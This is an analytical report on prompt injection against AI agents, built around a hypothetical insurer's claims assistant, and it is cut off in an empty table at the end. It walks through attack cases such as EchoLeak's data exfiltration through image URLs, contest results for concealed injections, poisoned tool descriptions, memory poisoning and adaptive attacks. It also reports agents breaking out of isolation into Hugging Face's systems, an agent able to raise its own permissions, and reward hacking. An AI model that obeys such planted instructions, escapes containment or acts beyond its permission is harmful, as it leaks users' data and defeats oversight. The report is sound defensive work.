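Injected instructions can be invisible to people. If a model accepts images or audio, the instructions can also be placed in those, and Brodt and colleagues cite examples of each.

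An injection is harder to trace when the assistant keeps a memory between conversations. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia warns that the assistant may, weeks later, act on a note planted in its memory, in a conversation unconnected with the attacker. By then the insurer may have deleted the email that planted it. Kasabji adds that most demonstrations so far have come from researchers rather than criminals.

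A malicious tool description can influence an agent even if the agent never uses the tool, because the agent reads the description of every connected tool to decide which to call. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports a study by the security vendor Ox Security of 542,207 open-source software components between July and October 2026. Among the MCP servers that Ox flagged, 22% contained prompt injection or poisoned tool descriptions, and 16% ran code when installed or imported. These are shares of the flagged servers, so they don't measure how common malicious servers are. Ox also found that 67% of servers ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, where a customer can't check the code.

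A malicious add-on can do harm without deceiving the model. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that a connector for sending email had started secretly copying every message to an outside address after a series of harmless versions. Ordinary code did the copying, so this was an attack on an AI system's supply chain but not a prompt injection.

### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. An attacker could use it to extract company data by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything.

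1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as if for a human reader. Microsoft's injection filter doesn't recognise it as an attack.
2. The email sits in the mailbox, where Copilot's retrieval system can find it. The employee needn't open it.
3. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question about work. Retrieval places the email in the context window beside internal documents.
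4. The model follows the email. It picks out something sensitive from the context and writes it into the web address of an image in its answer.
5. The employee's screen tries to load the image, which sends the address, with the secret in it, over the network. Copilot accepted images only from approved addresses, but one of the approved Microsoft services would fetch an outside page on request, and so passed the secret to the attacker.

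Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. Copilot opened only files that the employee was allowed to read, so a permission check would have found nothing wrong. The attack exploited gaps in a filter, in a rule that removed outside links, and in a list of approved addresses.

### The Gray Swan competition

The largest public measurement of indirect injection with a concealment rule comes from a contest that Gray Swan, an AI testing company, ran with government institutes and several model developers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts (3.2%) succeeded. The organisers hid the models' names so that participants wouldn't concentrate on famous ones.

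Each of the 41 scenarios has an ordinary task, a place for the attacker's text and a harmful action for the attacker to bring about. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker, who controls a marketing email, has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

The attack also had to stay hidden. Software checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and in most scenarios a language model then scored the agent's final answer for signs of the attack. If the agent took the action but told the user about it, the attempt usually failed. This rule is realistic because few users read the full log of an agent's actions.

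Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro across 37 scenarios, excluding four from a trial round. Attackers succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Scores on a hard science test had only a weak, statistically insignificant relation to robustness, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability in a single turn. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a criminal writing to an insurer would have to guess both. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off their filters.

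But these success rates may understate the risk. Many attempts were experiments by people with modest skill, which lowers the average. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts, more often than their success rates suggest, because many of those attacks failed the test of the final answer. The insurer still loses its money if the assistant mentions the payment. The contest also gave each attack only one turn. VentureBeat describes a test of GPT-5.2 by the firm Promptfoo in which the success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns. Those attacks were jailbreaks, so the numbers don't carry over to prompt injection, but they show how much a single-turn test might miss.

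The researchers then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks found on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. One template needed only small changes to succeed in 21 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds text that works on a strong model can therefore probably use it widely.

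### Later rounds and newer models

Gray Swan held an earlier contest in spring 2025 and counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts to make agents misbehave (Gray Swan, 2025). The indirect-injection contest is now a regular event, with rounds in April, June, July and August 2026, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

Developers now use attacks from these rounds to test new models. In July 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Opus 5 in its system card, the developer's report on a new model's tests. On the attacks from early 2026, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. When attackers had 15 attempts, the rates rose to 2.0% and 5.5%. The rate was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan supplied the test, but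 Anthropic was comparing its own product with its competitors', so an independent repetition would be welcome.

### What a hundred attempts achieve

Even if an attack succeeds only 0.5% of the time, the attacker can keep trying. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%.

To check the assumption that attempts are independent, the table compares the measured rates with those the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt. The rates for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and the rest from Anthropic's system card.

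| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The formula overestimates the risk every time, and the error grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose one attempt in ten succeeds against the assistants at 5 of every 100 companies, and no attempt succeeds at the other 95. The average success rate is 0.5%, so the formula gives a 39% chance of breaking into a company after 100 attempts, but the attacker would break into only about 5% of the companies.

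Anthropic's testers tried prompt injection on Opus 5 while it controlled a computer through the screen, making 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. Overall, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, all in the same scenario. If the successes had been spread at random, about nine scenarios would have had at least one. For an insurer, whether its own set-up resembles the scenario that failed matters much more than the average success rate.

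The formula understates the danger of repeated attempts, because an attacker who sees what failed can improve the next attempt. A text that has worked once is also likely to work again. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models those attacks had beaten, at least half succeeded again. An attacker with such a text could have a chance nearer one in two than one in 200 at the next company using the same model.

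The rate for a single attempt also varies between tests. For Opus 4.5, it was 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% in the test that The Decoder reports, which used only very strong attacks.

### Defences inside the model

Developers can train a model on examples of injections, rewarding it when it ignores the planted instruction and finishes the user's task. They can also teach it that the developer's and deployer's instructions outrank the user's, and that text from tools has no authority. Deployers can add written reminders. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says Microsoft combines strengthened standing instructions with a filter called Prompt Shields and with "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it.

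AgentDojo, a common test of such measures, gives an agent everyday tasks such as handling email and plants an instruction in what one of its tools returns. It scores separately whether the agent completes the user's task and whether it carries out the attacker's. Reflection AI ran 11 models through its own version of the test, with 949 attacks on each. It then added a short policy to tell the agent that tool results are data and that only the user's request counts. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 43.4% to 1.1% for Inkling 1T, the weakest model, and from 32.5% to 5.2% for GPT-OSS-120B.

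That is a large gain from a few sentences, but every attack used the same fixed message. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 3.1% without the policy. Gray Swan then tested Beam in different software with Shade, an automated attacker that gets up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual attempts rarely succeeded, but repeated attempts could still succeed in most scenarios. The policy would also need to change for the claims assistant, which has to act on requests in customers' emails.

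Letting a model reason before it acts doesn't reliably protect it from prompt injection. In Anthropic's coding tests, reasoning lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0%. In a web browser, the rate was higher with reasoning (31.5%) than without it (17.8%).

### Attacks adapted to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) shows why a fixed set of attacks is a poor test of a defence. The researchers took 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections and attacked each with methods adapted to it. Most of the defences had been published with attack success rates near zero. An automated attacker repeatedly proposed a text, checked how close it came to working, and revised it. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

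The original reports may have been correct, but they measured protection against attackers who hadn't seen the defence. A criminal who can buy access to the same product will soon have seen it.

Training a model on more attacks does not always make it safer. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which two automated tools attacked the same small model. One found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained the model on each collection separately, then tested both versions with unfamiliar kinds of attack on 40 tasks known to be vulnerable. In the worst case, attackers hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the model trained on the smaller one in 11. A difference of eight tasks could be luck, but the larger collection also gave the weaker defence in three of the four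 set-ups. The researchers think much of the larger collection repeated the same few tricks in different words.

The PIPETTE system rewards an attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains an agent to check that each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks on AgentDojo succeeded against the trained agent less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who rewrote their texts over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 vulnerable tasks.

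### A filter that is right 99% of the time

A separate filter can read each email before the assistant does. Suppose the insurer receives 100,000 emails a month, 10 of which contain injections. Its filter catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If *b* is the share of emails that are attacks, *t* the share of attacks the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless emails it flags, the probability that a flagged email is an attack is

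*tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The filter flags about 10 real attacks and 1,000 harmless emails, so only about 1% of the emails it flags are attacks. To raise that share to half, the insurer would need a filter that flags only one harmless email in 10,000.

The harm from false alarms depends on what happens to the flagged emails. If the software deletes them, 1,000 customers a month get no reply. In one test reported by Help Net Security, an agent protected by the filter PromptGuard finished only 16% of its users' tasks while under attack, because the filter also discarded information the agent needed. If the insurer has someone check each alarm for two minutes, the work takes about 33 hours a month. The insurer could afford that, but staff who find 100 false alarms for every real one will probably stop looking carefully. It would take less work to let the assistant read a flagged email but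 not pay or send anything because of it.

The 99% is also measured on known attacks. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's filter because its wording didn't look like an attack.

### Injection in real use

Much of the evidence still comes from researchers. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, according to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026). Brodt and colleagues analysed 36 studies and incidents involving production systems and found that attacks had grown from three stages to as many as five. The later stages include planting a memory and spreading to other users.

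People also use the technique outside research experiments. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers online with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for praise. The servers and skills that Ox flagged are a more serious sign, since 44% of the skills contained instructions for agents to send data out. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for attacking agents in this way.

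Nobody knows how many injected emails reach companies each month, or how many work. The absence of a well-known theft is weak reassurance, because an attack that meets the competition's concealment rule leaves the victim with a normal-looking answer. The insurer might discover that a claim file had leaked but never connect the leak to an invoice.

### Whether a robust model is enough

The case against relying on the model alone runs as follows:

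1. Trusted instructions and untrusted text reach the model in one shared input, with no enforced boundary.
2. The model separates them by learned judgement, which will sometimes be wrong.
3. Attackers adapt, so they will look for the cases in which it is wrong.
4. An agent that could do serious harm therefore needs some safeguard that still works after the model has been fooled.

The recent fall in attack success rates is the best counterevidence. The table gives Anthropic's results for models that reason before acting. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success.

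| Setting | Opus 4.8 alone | Opus 5 alone | Opus 5 with added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

Both models have the same shared input, so the falling rates don't contradict the first premise, but they do show that sharing an input matters less than it may seem. A human clerk also reads honest and dishonest letters in the same way, and usually handles both properly.

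Learned judgement has clearly become much better, which challenges the second premise. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* draws its optimistic conclusion from the zero in the last row, but also recalls OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. That zero reflects the model combined with a filter on incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. The test made ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, so roughly one similar scenario in 43 could still be breakable. The improvement is also uneven, so a good score in one setting is weak evidence about another. Attackers succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 in 0.45% of attempts in coding but 29.7% in the browser, without added safeguards.

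Anthropic trained its coding attacker on earlier models before using it on Opus 5, so an attacker adapted to Opus 5 itself might do better. The company was still preparing its live contest for outsiders. The third premise therefore stands, although attackers now have to work harder. Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote *The Promptware Kill Chain*, takes a similar view in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He considers prevention impossible in general but sees great progress in specific cases.

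No safeguard is perfect, and an imperfect one may be acceptable when little is at stake. If the insurer receives 1,000 injected emails a year and 0.2% succeed, it suffers two successful attacks. If each can cost at most a £500 payment, the insurer loses up to £1,000 a year, which it might accept as it accepts some ordinary fraud. Two attacks would be far too many if each could export every customer's medical records. Employees fall for fraudulent emails too, but an email that deceives one clerk may not deceive the next, while every insurer using the same model has much the same weakness at the same time.

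A robust model may be enough protection for an assistant that only drafts letters for a handler to read, but an assistant that can pay claims and send files needs a limit on losses that doesn't depend on the model's judgement, such as a payment system that blocks any payment above £500.

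## Security rules enforced outside the model

A payment system that blocks payments above £500 will block them whether the AI assistant is working properly, mistaken or hijacked. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that developers should secure agents this way throughout, treating the model as an untrusted component and enforcing limits at the point where the agent acts. An operating system does the same when it controls which files a program may open without trusting the program. The paper supports making models more resistant to attacks, but argues that an agent's security shouldn't depend on the model alone.

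### The reference monitor

A reference monitor is a component that checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs. For the claims assistant, it would sit between the model and its tools. If a hidden instruction leads the model to try to email Helen Marsh's claim file to a stranger, the monitor blocks the email because the policy doesn't allow that address. Any justification the model writes has no effect, because the monitor's decision depends only on the request and the policy.

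The trusted computing base is everything that has to work correctly for the rules to hold. It includes the monitor, the operating system, the software that isolates the agent, and the policy itself, but not the model. Designers try to keep it small, because a flaw anywhere in it can defeat the rules. They also have to stop the agent from altering it. The paper describes a coding agent, Amp, that could edit its own settings file, including the list of commands it could run without asking. An attacker's text could therefore lead the agent to give itself more permissions.

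The monitor also has to check every action, a requirement called complete mediation. If the insurer's monitor checks emails but the assistant can also load images from the web, an attacker can leak data through the image requests, as in EchoLeak. Anthropic's Claude Code once had a similar gap. It asked the programmer's permission before running many commands that could send data out, but ran one such command without asking.

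### Eleven attacks on real products

The paper applies these principles to 11 attacks that researchers demonstrated on products such as ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot and the coding agent Devin. Most of the attacks violated more than one principle.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Data doesn't reach anyone who shouldn't have it | 11 |
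| Least privilege | The agent has only the permissions its task needs | 6 |
| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every action | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent can't alter the trusted computing base | 2 |
| Allowance for human error | The design still works when people make mistakes | 2 |

The counts are approximate because the paper's summary omits a few violations described in its case descriptions. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the 11 attacks come from one researcher's blog, *Embrace the Red*, which is also among the paper's listed affiliations. Many of the attacks were demonstrations of data theft, so it is unsurprising that information flow failed every time.

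The exercise shows that a system fully following these principles would have stopped the attacks, but not that anyone can build such a system for a useful agent. For several of the attacks, the paper describes the necessary defence as an open problem.

### The lethal trifecta

Some leaks can be ruled out with a much simpler rule. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned against giving one agent all of the following:

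- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
- a way to communicate with the outside world.

An attacker needs all three to steal data by prompt injection, so removing any one of them prevents the theft. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that an agent with no way to send anything out can't leak a document, whatever instructions an attacker puts in its context.

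The claims assistant has all three, and the insurer would lose something by removing any of them.

| What the insurer removes | What the assistant can still do | What it can no longer do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | Answer general questions about cover, one email at a time | Look up a customer's policy or assess her claim |
| Untrusted content | Search the insurer's own manuals for staff | Read customers' emails and invoices |
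| Outside communication | Read a claim and draft the reply | Send letters without a handler |

The insurer loses least by removing the assistant's ability to communicate with the outside. If the assistant drafts 500 letters a day and a handler takes a minute to check and send each one, that adds a little over eight hours of work a day, or roughly one full-time job. Under either of the other two options, the assistant can't handle claims at all.

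The rule is easy to apply too loosely. Outside communication includes web searches, links, images and the reference field of a bank payment, which could carry a few words of a medical report to whoever receives the money. Untrusted content includes much of what is already in the insurer's files, since customers and plumbers wrote many of the letters. The rule covers only leaks. A hijacked assistant with no private data could still pay the wrong person, so payments need their own limit.

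*Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a more flexible version, called a fence. The agent starts with all its tools but loses the risky ones once it reads anything untrusted. In one of the paper's examples, a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well, and the fence removes the payment tool when the agent opens the bill. But if the agent had to open the bill to learn the amount, it couldn't pay the bill either. A fence suits tasks where the risky action comes before the reading. Claims usually start with a customer's email, so the assistant would lose its risky tools at the beginning.

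### Planning before reading: CaMeL

Another approach lets the agent keep its tools but stops untrusted text from influencing how it uses them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a two-model design proposed by Willison. The privileged model has the tools and never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds software that runs the privileged model's plan and checks each tool call.

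Suppose a handler asks the assistant to email Helen Marsh to acknowledge her claim and state the total on the plumber's invoice. The invoice, attached to Marsh's email, contains an instruction in white text for the assistant to send the full claim file to an outside address. A system like CaMeL would handle this request as follows.

1. The planning model reads the handler's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches Marsh's latest email, asks the isolated model for the invoice total, looks up Marsh's address in the policy record, and sends the acknowledgement.
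2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software with no model in it, starts running the program. It fetches the email and stores the invoice under a name such as "invoice". The planning model can use that name in its program but never sees the contents.
3. The isolated model receives the invoice and the question about the total. In *SPA* (2026), a related system, its answer must also fit a format declared in advance, in this case a number. Even if the white type deceives the model completely, it can only return a number.
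4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The total came from the invoice, and the address came from the insurer's own records.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the request against the policy. The address is trustworthy and the letter contains nothing that Marsh may not see, so it sends the email.

The injected instruction in white type has no effect, because no line of the program sends the claim file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis of such designs, states that an injection "can add no call".

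An injection can still change the contents of a planned call, so the last check matters. If the handler had asked the assistant to reply to the address given in the email, an attacker could have supplied that address without changing the plan. The interpreter would have a record that the address came from an outsider's text, so it could block the letter or ask the handler first.

This protection requires the planning model to write its program without reading the email. If Marsh's email also says that the pipe has burst again, a program written only to acknowledge the invoice will ignore that.

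### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents through FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft.

One label lists who may read a piece of data, and another records whether the data is trusted. Anything the model writes inherits the labels of everything it has read. If *R*(*x*) is the set of people who may read *x*, then the permitted readers of a text based on both *x* and *y* are

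*R*(*x*, *y*) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*)

The result is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are trusted.

Costa and colleagues give two rules based on these labels. An agent may send data only if every recipient is permitted to read that data. It may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data has influenced the request. Here is how such a system would handle the same email from Marsh.

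1. The email tool labels Marsh's message as untrusted and readable by Marsh and the claims staff. It labels the invoice as untrusted and readable by Marsh, the claims staff and the plumber.
2. The assistant reads both and writes a summary. The summary is untrusted, and only Marsh and the claims staff may read it.
3. The white type deceives the model, which asks to email the summary to the outside address. The monitor finds that the recipient isn't a permitted reader and refuses.
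4. The assistant could still send the summary to Marsh under the rule about readers, but not to the plumber.
5. The assistant asks to pay the invoice. It has read untrusted text, so the rule about consequential actions blocks the payment.

The monitor prevented the leak even though the model followed the attacker's instructions. But the rule that blocked the payment would also block every other payment the assistant requested after reading a customer's email.

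FIDES reduces this problem by hiding untrusted text behind a name, as CaMeL does, so that the planning model's context remains trusted. Unlike CaMeL, it can plan as it goes, because it can ask an isolated model for a very limited answer and then act on it. For example, it might ask whether the email reports water damage and accept only "yes" or "no". That answer contains at most one bit, which leaves no room for new instructions, but it can still do harm if the question is important enough. If the assistant asks whether a claim is valid and pays whenever the answer is "yes", an attacker can trigger a payment just by causing that answer.

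Labels can also miss what an agent reveals by its choice of actions. Suppose the assistant writes to the plumber only when the medical report describes a serious injury. The letter may contain nothing confidential, but a plumber who knows the rule learns about the injury just by receiving the letter. Costa and colleagues don't try to prevent this kind of leak, because that would mean blocking almost every action outsiders can see once the agent has read something secret.

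### What the protection costs

All three systems have been evaluated on AgentDojo. The table shows the main results. The averages for FIDES and *Bounded Agents* were calculated from their published figures.

| System | Successful attacks without and with it | Tasks completed without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES, tested by Costa and colleagues | 152, then 0 | 84%, then 50% |
| CaMeL in strict mode, tested by Choi and colleagues | 49.1% of data injections, then 0% | 86.5%, then 36.5% |
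| *Bounded Agents*, tested by Muruaga | 75% to 100% of attempts at data theft, then 0% | 84%, then 76% |

The tests used different models and attacks, so they don't show which system is best.

FIDES ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Its effect on task completion varied widely between settings. In banking, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of its tasks and FIDES 52.5%. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow what it says, which the rules prevent. Adding the rules to an ordinary agent lowered completion even more, to an average of about 42% across the four settings. With OpenAI's o1, a better model, the share of travel tasks that FIDES completed rose from 41% to 68%.

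The result of zero successful attacks needs some qualification. Costa and colleagues marked data as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, whereas the insurer would have to label its data without knowing the attacks in advance. AgentDojo's own scoring also counted three successful attacks on FIDES. The researchers checked these by hand and excluded them because their criteria did not count actions that the policy allowed or had blocked, or attacks that only altered text, though an insurer might still object to a letter that an attacker had altered.

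Choi and colleagues tested **CaMeL** against 108 attacks, all using false data of the kind described earlier, such as a forged sender. Its strict mode, which also tracks what the agent's choices reveal, stopped them all, though the true success rate for similar attacks could still be as high as about 3%. In normal mode, 23.1% succeeded because a programming error sometimes dropped the "untrusted" label when the isolated model extracted a value. Choi and colleagues reported the error to CaMeL's developers. Such a large effect from one mistake in the label-tracking software shows why the trusted computing base should be small.

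Defences with much lower overhead gave partial protection. Progent, which checks each tool call against a policy, let 22.2% of the attacks succeed, while the agent completed 81.4% of its tasks.

***Bounded Agents*** tracks kinds of action instead of individual pieces of data. Its policy can, for example, forbid an agent from both reading confidential files and sending messages outside the company in the same session. It also checks each action against the task the user declared at the start.

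Muruaga tested the rules as if the model were completely compromised, by inserting the attacker's tool call himself after the agent's first legitimate step. No attempt to steal data succeeded, but 12.1% of attempts to manipulate records did, down from 90.5%. The system completed 8.6 percentage points fewer tasks than an unprotected agent when the test simulated a person approving high-impact actions, and 13.9 points fewer when the system refused those actions outright.

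On InjecAgent, another set of tests, the system blocked all 544 attempts at data theft. But 60.4% of 510 attacks meant to harm the user directly succeeded, because they needed only one permitted action with harmful details, such as a payment to the wrong account. When Muruaga removed a single rule from the policy, the success rate for data theft rose from zero to 39.9%. The system also keeps no record of what an agent did in earlier sessions, so an agent could read a file in one session and send it in another.

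Muruaga is an independent researcher who designed the system, wrote its rules and ran the tests himself. He corrected faulty rules in trial runs before recording the final results, so the rules may work better in these tests than they would at an unfamiliar company. The results are promising, but someone else needs to repeat the tests, using rules written before they have seen the attacks.

### When everything becomes confidential

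Inherited labels tend to become more restrictive. Suppose the assistant writes a monthly report from 200 claim files, each of which only the customer concerned and the claims manager may read. Only the claims manager may read all 200, so the report inherits a label that lets only the manager read it. The manager can't have the assistant send the report to the board, even if it contains only the finding that burst pipes cost 12% more than last year.

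*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. It happens because nobody can reliably tell which parts of a model's input influenced its answer, so the software has to assume all of them did. The paper suggests measuring how much the answer changes when a document is removed, or examining the model's internal workings. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds the messages that influenced an answer and regenerates the answer from those alone, so it inherits fewer labels.

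For now, companies have to allow exceptions, which weaken the guarantee. Declassification lets selected confidential information out, such as totals based on at least 50 claims. Endorsement allows the system to treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves that even a fully compromised model can't break the policy if its plan contains no endorsements and the labels and checks are correct. But both attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests did so because the plan had endorsed untrusted data. The planning model made those endorsements before it had read anything from the attacker, so the attacker didn't have to trick it into making them.

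Blocking an action also leaves the task unfinished. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, treats ways of completing a task after a block as a separate area of research. The insurer's simplest option is to pass the task to a handler, which is safe but makes the assistant less useful.

### Exact rules for vague requests

A monitor can enforce only exact rules, and people's instructions are rarely exact. If a handler writes "sort out the Marsh claim and keep everyone informed", it isn't clear whether "everyone" includes the plumber, or whether keeping him informed means telling him about Marsh's injury.

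Even a clear rule can be hard for a monitor to apply. If the rule is "Don't share medical details", a monitor on the network may detect only that the assistant is uploading a file. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this the semantic gap and notes that ordinary computers have layers that help close it. For example, the operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which websites receive its cookies. Agents turn a general request into commands without such layers.

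The paper proposes software that translates requests into formal policies and checks the translation. A policy is correct if it matches the request for every action in every situation the agent could reach. No program can check that exactly, because the request is ambiguous. Existing systems usually have a language model write the policy and then use it unchecked. That is safer than letting a model approve each action, because the monitor enforcing the policy applies the same rules every time, but the rules themselves may be wrong.

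Because household claims are similar, the insurer's managers could write one security policy for all of them, such as one that allows the agent to send letters only to the policyholder and the insurer's own staff. An agent told to "keep everyone informed" could then not write to the plumber, even if the handler had meant to include him.

### False data in a correct plan

None of these designs can check whether what an outsider writes is true. Hidden text in the plumber's invoice may make the isolated model return £900 instead of £640, and the interpreter will put £900 in the letter. Costa and colleagues give the example of an email that causes the isolated model to write an empty summary. The agent takes the right steps and contacts the right person, but sends the wrong content.

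Choi and colleagues found that using CaMeL's two models without its policy checks only reduced the success rate of data injections from 49.1% to 25.0%. The plans were intact, but the isolated model had extracted false values from the attackers' text.

A stricter policy that required every detail of a payment to come from a trusted source would prevent the assistant from paying any invoice, because the amount always comes from an outsider. The insurer has to make an exception and limit the possible loss. It might let the assistant accept an amount below £500 from the invoice, but pay only an account that the insurer has already verified. A false invoice could then cost at most £500, and the money would go to a known business that the insurer could ask to return it.

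### Whether better models would be enough

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* answers two objections. The first is that developers should make models more robust instead of adding outside controls, which cost money, slow agents down and stop them from completing some tasks. The figures above partly support this objection. In Choi and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 without added defences resisted all but 0.2% of 935 ordinary injections. CaMeL's strict mode could hardly improve on that, but it reduced the share of tasks completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

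The paper replies that a model has to guess what an ambiguous instruction permits, and that it may behave differently when someone repeats or rewords a request. A monitor applies the same stated rule each time. Adding another model as a guard doesn't fully solve this, because attackers can prepare a separate trick for each model and combine the tricks.

The point about ambiguity is weaker than it looks, because whoever writes the monitor's policy has to interpret the same vague instruction. However, people can read a written rule and correct it before the agent acts. The point about consistency is stronger, and the same experiment supports it. The model that resisted nearly every ordinary injection failed against about half of the attacks that used false data.

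A developer can use both a model's judgment and rules enforced outside the model. The paper mentions that Claude Code combines a model's assessment of each action with fixed permission rules and optional isolation by the operating system.

### Whether capable models can be contained

The opposite objection is that controls outside the model will fail as models improve, because a capable enough agent will find a flaw in whatever confines it. The paper cites the cryptographer Matthew Green for this view and discusses the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their isolation and into Hugging Face's systems.

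It replies that the controls in that incident didn't fully apply the principles of complete mediation, least privilege and secure information flow, so their failure doesn't show that containment can't work. It also argues that explicit rules have advantages however capable the model is, because people can read them, compare them with a specification, and tighten them without losing existing protection. If the insurer adds a ban on emailing spreadsheets, everything the monitor blocked before stays blocked. Retraining a model, by contrast, may remove one weakness and create another.

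The reply is sound but hard to test, because someone can always blame an escape on the designers' failure to apply a principle rather than on the principles themselves. Companies need to know whether real engineers can fully apply these principles to a system that a capable model is probing. The paper acknowledges that this is hard, particularly when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

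The objection is therefore strongest for agents that need wide access to networks and software, as many coding and research agents do, and weaker for the claims assistant, which needs only a few narrow tools. The insurer can also remove a tool. If the assistant's account isn't authorised to make payments, the assistant can't make one just by getting past the monitor. It would have to break into the payment system or steal someone else's credentials.

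## Unauthorised actions that no attacker caused

A customer sends a reminder with the plumber's £640 invoice attached again, and the claims assistant pays it a second time. The insurer loses £640, and a filter for injected instructions would not have prevented this because nobody attacked the assistant.

### Permission and motive

An action is unauthorised if it falls outside what the user, the deployer or the owner of the affected system permitted, whatever the agent's motive. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But it had no permission to be in Hugging Face's systems, and the company still had to replace stolen credentials.

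Permission is also easier to establish than motive. The insurer can look up who may approve a payment, while researchers disagree about whether a model has motives at all. But an agent can have access without permission. The payment system accepted the second £640 payment, although nobody at the insurer would have agreed to pay one bill twice.

Permission is often implied. A handler who asks the assistant to settle a claim has also allowed it to open the file. If no written rule covers an action, a fair test is whether a competent new employee would have asked before taking it. An authorised action can still turn out badly, as when the assistant follows the insurer's rules exactly and the rules are too generous.

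### Four causes

These actions have at least four causes, and each calls for a different repair.

- **A factual mistake.** The agent is wrong about the world, for example about whether the insurer has already paid an invoice.
- **A misread instruction.** The agent pursues something other than what the person meant.
- **A shortcut.** The agent meets the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming, or reward hacking when the goal is a score.
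- **Crossing a known limit.** The agent does something that its instructions told it not to do.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent that has to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. They present this as a shortcut, but any of the four causes could lead to the same action. Any of them could also lead an agent told to "clean up" a disk to delete a folder.

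| Cause | The uptime agent disables security updates | The clean-up agent deletes photographs of claims |
|---|---|---|
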